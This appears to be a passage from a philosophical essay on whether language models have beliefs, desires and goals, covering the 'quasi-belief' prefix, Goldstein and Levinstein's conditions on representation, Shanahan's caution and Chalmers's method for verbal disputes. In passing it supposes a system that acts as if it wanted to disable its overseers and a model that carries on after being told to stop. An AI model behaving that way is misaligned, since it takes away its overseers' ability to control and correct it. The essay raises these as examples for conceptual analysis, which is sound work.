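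The contributor also announced that once "quasi-belief" has appeared in one of their texts, a plain "belief" later on will mean the same thing unless they specify otherwise. This shortcut makes the text easier to read, but it removes the mark where readers most need it, several pages after the definition. It more or less amounts to keeping the word.

Another participant pointed out that a writer could use the prefix to mean "I don't know whether this is a genuine belief, and my argument doesn't depend on it" or to mean "Language models don't have genuine beliefs, only quasi-beliefs." The second is a claim about minds and needs an argument. The participant feared that writers would shift from the first use to the second as the term spread, and the contributor agreed that the prefix should only set the question aside.

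By Chalmers's definition, "this model has a quasi-goal" never implies "this model has no real goal", because people satisfy the definition too. The fear that readers will draw that inference is still reasonable, since "quasi" usually suggests that something falls short, as a quasi-official statement does. The contributor imagined a man called Dan whose friends suspect that he has no conscious experience, but who are more concerned for now with hiding his surprise party. They can ask whether Dan quasi-believes their story about why they bought confetti. If he does, and he turns out to be an ordinary man, then he also believes it. The announcement of a talk by Chalmers, Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, is suitably careful in calling language models "at least quasi-agents".

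A third participant thought the prefix suggested too much likeness to people. A model may behave very like a person in one setting and bizarrely in another, and "quasi-belief" makes this sound like a slightly imprecise belief. The participant compared it to calling rationalisation "quasi-rationality", when rationalisation imitates reasoning but does not approximate it. The participant preferred a separate label for each context, tied to a record of which usual consequences of belief hold there and which fail. They added that even "behaviour" gets its meaning from people and animals, so Chalmers would next need "quasi-behaviour", and so on.

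The contributor replied that "behaviour" means something anyone can observe, such as the words a model produced. This seems enough to stop the regress. The contributor answered the main objection by saying that the prefix implies nothing about how a model's beliefs relate to a person's. That is true of the definition, but the objection was about what readers will expect, which a definition only partly determines. A record of which consequences hold in which contexts would be more informative than any prefix, but it would take years to compile, and the programmer needs to ask about Linux before then.

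One participant on the other side objected that the prefix exaggerates the difference between models and people, because human beliefs and goals are untidy and probably have more in common with a model's than with the neat versions in mathematical theories. The contributor answered that "belief" ordinarily means whatever people have, tidy or not.

One participant had instead been writing "~belief", which is quicker to type, but the contributor hesitated because the tilde already means "approximately". Another doubted that most people would follow Chalmers's definition and asked for simpler language. The contributor's informal version was to say that a model "consistently behaves as if" it has a certain goal. This is probably better than any prefix for a sentence or two, since nobody has to learn it, but it would become tiresome over a long paper.

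### When the ordinary question needs an answer

Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give three reasons for asking whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. First, people understand one another in these terms and need to know whether the terms would be more than metaphors when applied to models. Second, whether something can be harmed may depend on whether it has desires that can go unsatisfied. Third, people discussing AI safety often assume that AI systems will have goals.

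The strongest reason concerns harm. Even if leaving a desire unsatisfied can harm whoever has it, an unsatisfied quasi-desire is not by itself evidence of harm. If it were, lifting a Roomba off a dirty floor would be evidence of harm to the Roomba. Here the prefix sets aside whether the system really has desires, which is what the questioner wants to know, so Strawson's complaint about changing the subject is fair. The other two reasons are weaker. Quasi-desires may be enough to predict what a model will do, and a system that behaves in every situation as though it wanted to disable its overseers is dangerous even if it wants nothing.

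Goldstein and Levinstein approach the ordinary question through existing philosophical theories, most of which explain beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They collect five conditions on representation:

- The system's internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways that resemble everyday human reasoning.
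- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arose through a process of selection, as evolved traits do.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Their main example for the first is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Probes that read the model's activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. These probes were much more accurate than the one in the maze experiment, but they too show only that the activations contain the information. For the second condition, Goldstein and Levinstein rely on studies in which a model's output depended on its internal states.

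They are more tentative about dispositions to act. They say the crucial question is whether a model's output is stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. So on their account language models represent the world, but it remains open whether the models want anything.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call ChatGPT a complete cognitive agent. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they infer directly from a model's ability to answer questions and make suggestions that it has beliefs and desires. This avoids choosing a theory of desire first, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a system could make suggestions without wanting anything.

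Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike existing minds that the ordinary question has no definite answer under our concepts. People would then have to decide which concepts of mind would be useful for such systems, and the question would become another choice of definition.

Shanahan recommends restraint while such questions are open. He imagines that Alice asks her partner Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Both answer "Burundi", and Alice might casually remark that they both knew. But Bob understands that a person has asked him something, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could look it up if she doubted him. The language model in BOT produces a likely continuation of a text and has no way to check it against the world. Shanahan concludes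 that BOT doesn't really know the answer. He uses "really" to ask whether we would still want to say "know" after learning more about how the system works, not to suggest that there is some deep metaphysical fact about knowledge.

The same test works for "goal", though he wrote mainly about belief, knowledge and reasoning. One of his examples is SayCan, a robot that does household jobs such as clearing up spills. Its language model scores possible steps, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be, and a separate module estimates whether the robot can currently do each one. After learning this, people would probably still say that the robot has the goal of clearing up the spill, at least as a target set by somebody else. They might hesitate to say it of the language model, which doesn't detect whether there is a sponge.

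Restraint was easier to recommend in 2022, when the usual example was a chatbot like BOT. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan wrote that the need for caution with "belief" gradually lessens as systems gain capabilities. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and corrects it can check its output in at least one way that BOT could not.

### Barring the word

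Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), had earlier described a method for finding out whether a dispute depends on a contested word. He begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, so that the two always face each other. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who agree about all this can disagree only about "go round". Roughly, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. His method has three steps:

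1. Bar the word, and preferably its undisputed synonyms too.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth matters to the original dispute. As a rough test, if they came to agree that this sentence was true, they would agree that the original was true, and if they came to agree that it was false, they would agree that the original was false.
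3. If they find one, the original dispute is at least partly about the facts, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute is verbal, with one exception.

The engineer and her neighbour did something similar when they described the thermostat without the word "goal". A language model is harder to describe this way because people don't already agree on how it works.

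Suppose Ann says that GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grids and mazes, has the goal of reaching the marked square, and Ben disagrees. By "goal", Ann means an outcome that a system brings about despite obstacles, while Ben means an internal objective, as in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. They agree not to use "goal", "aim", "want" or "objective". Ben now has to restate his definition, and says he is looking for a part of the network that scores possible routes or moves and so determines which one the model takes.

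They then try some sentences without the barred words:

- **"The model would usually still reach the square if somebody rearranged the walls."** Both accept this, at least for grids like those in the experiment.
- **"The network has a part that scores routes or moves."** Ann thinks so and Ben doubts it, and experiments on the activations could help to settle it. But if both became convinced that there was no such part, Ann would still say that the model has a goal, because her definition doesn't require one. The sentence fails the second half of Chalmers's test.
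- **"The model would carry on to the square if somebody told it halfway to stop."** They may disagree about this too, and a safety researcher would want to know the answer. But neither of them would change their mind about whether the model has a goal because of it.

If every other sentence they try turns out in one of these ways, their original dispute is verbal, although they have discovered two factual questions more worth arguing about. Chalmers suggests using subscripts at this point. In his example, one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, then ask which of them moral responsibility requires.

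Similarly, Ann can call her kind of goal a goal₁ and Ben can call his a goal₂. The model probably has the goal₁ of reaching the square, but nobody has yet shown whether it has the corresponding goal₂. A system can have a goal₁ without a goal₂, as the robot mouse does when it finds its cheese by looking up moves in a table. Subscripts also make a bad argument easier to spot. "The model has a goal, and an engineer can redirect anything that has a goal by changing one part of it" seems to imply that an engineer can redirect the model this way. With subscripts, the first "goal" becomes "goal₁" and the second becomes "goal₂", which shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

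Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Suppose Cara accepts Ann's definition but thinks the model works only in small mazes. She and Ann can bar the word "goal" and still disagree about whether the model would get lost in a much bigger maze. They can settle that by testing the model in one.

The exception to the method is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", speakers who barred it might have no way to state a real moral disagreement. A listener might say that Ann and Ben have left out whether the model really wants to reach the square, and that no other words express this question. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only especially primitive concepts. Ann could ask the listener whether she means that the model would feel something if it failed, or that failure would be bad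 for it. If she means either, she can restate her question in terms of experience or harm. If she means neither, she needs to argue that wanting is one of those primitive concepts, because barring words can't establish whether it is.

Chalmers also accepts that some verbal disputes matter. A court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and calling something torture can change how people treat it. Suppose a law required companies to report any AI system that "pursues goals of its own". A company's lawyer couldn't satisfy the court by distinguishing goal₁ from goal₂, because the company's duties would depend on which of them the law meant. The legislators could have avoided much of this dispute by barring the word from the law and naming the behaviour companies had to report, such as continuing a task after an order to stop.
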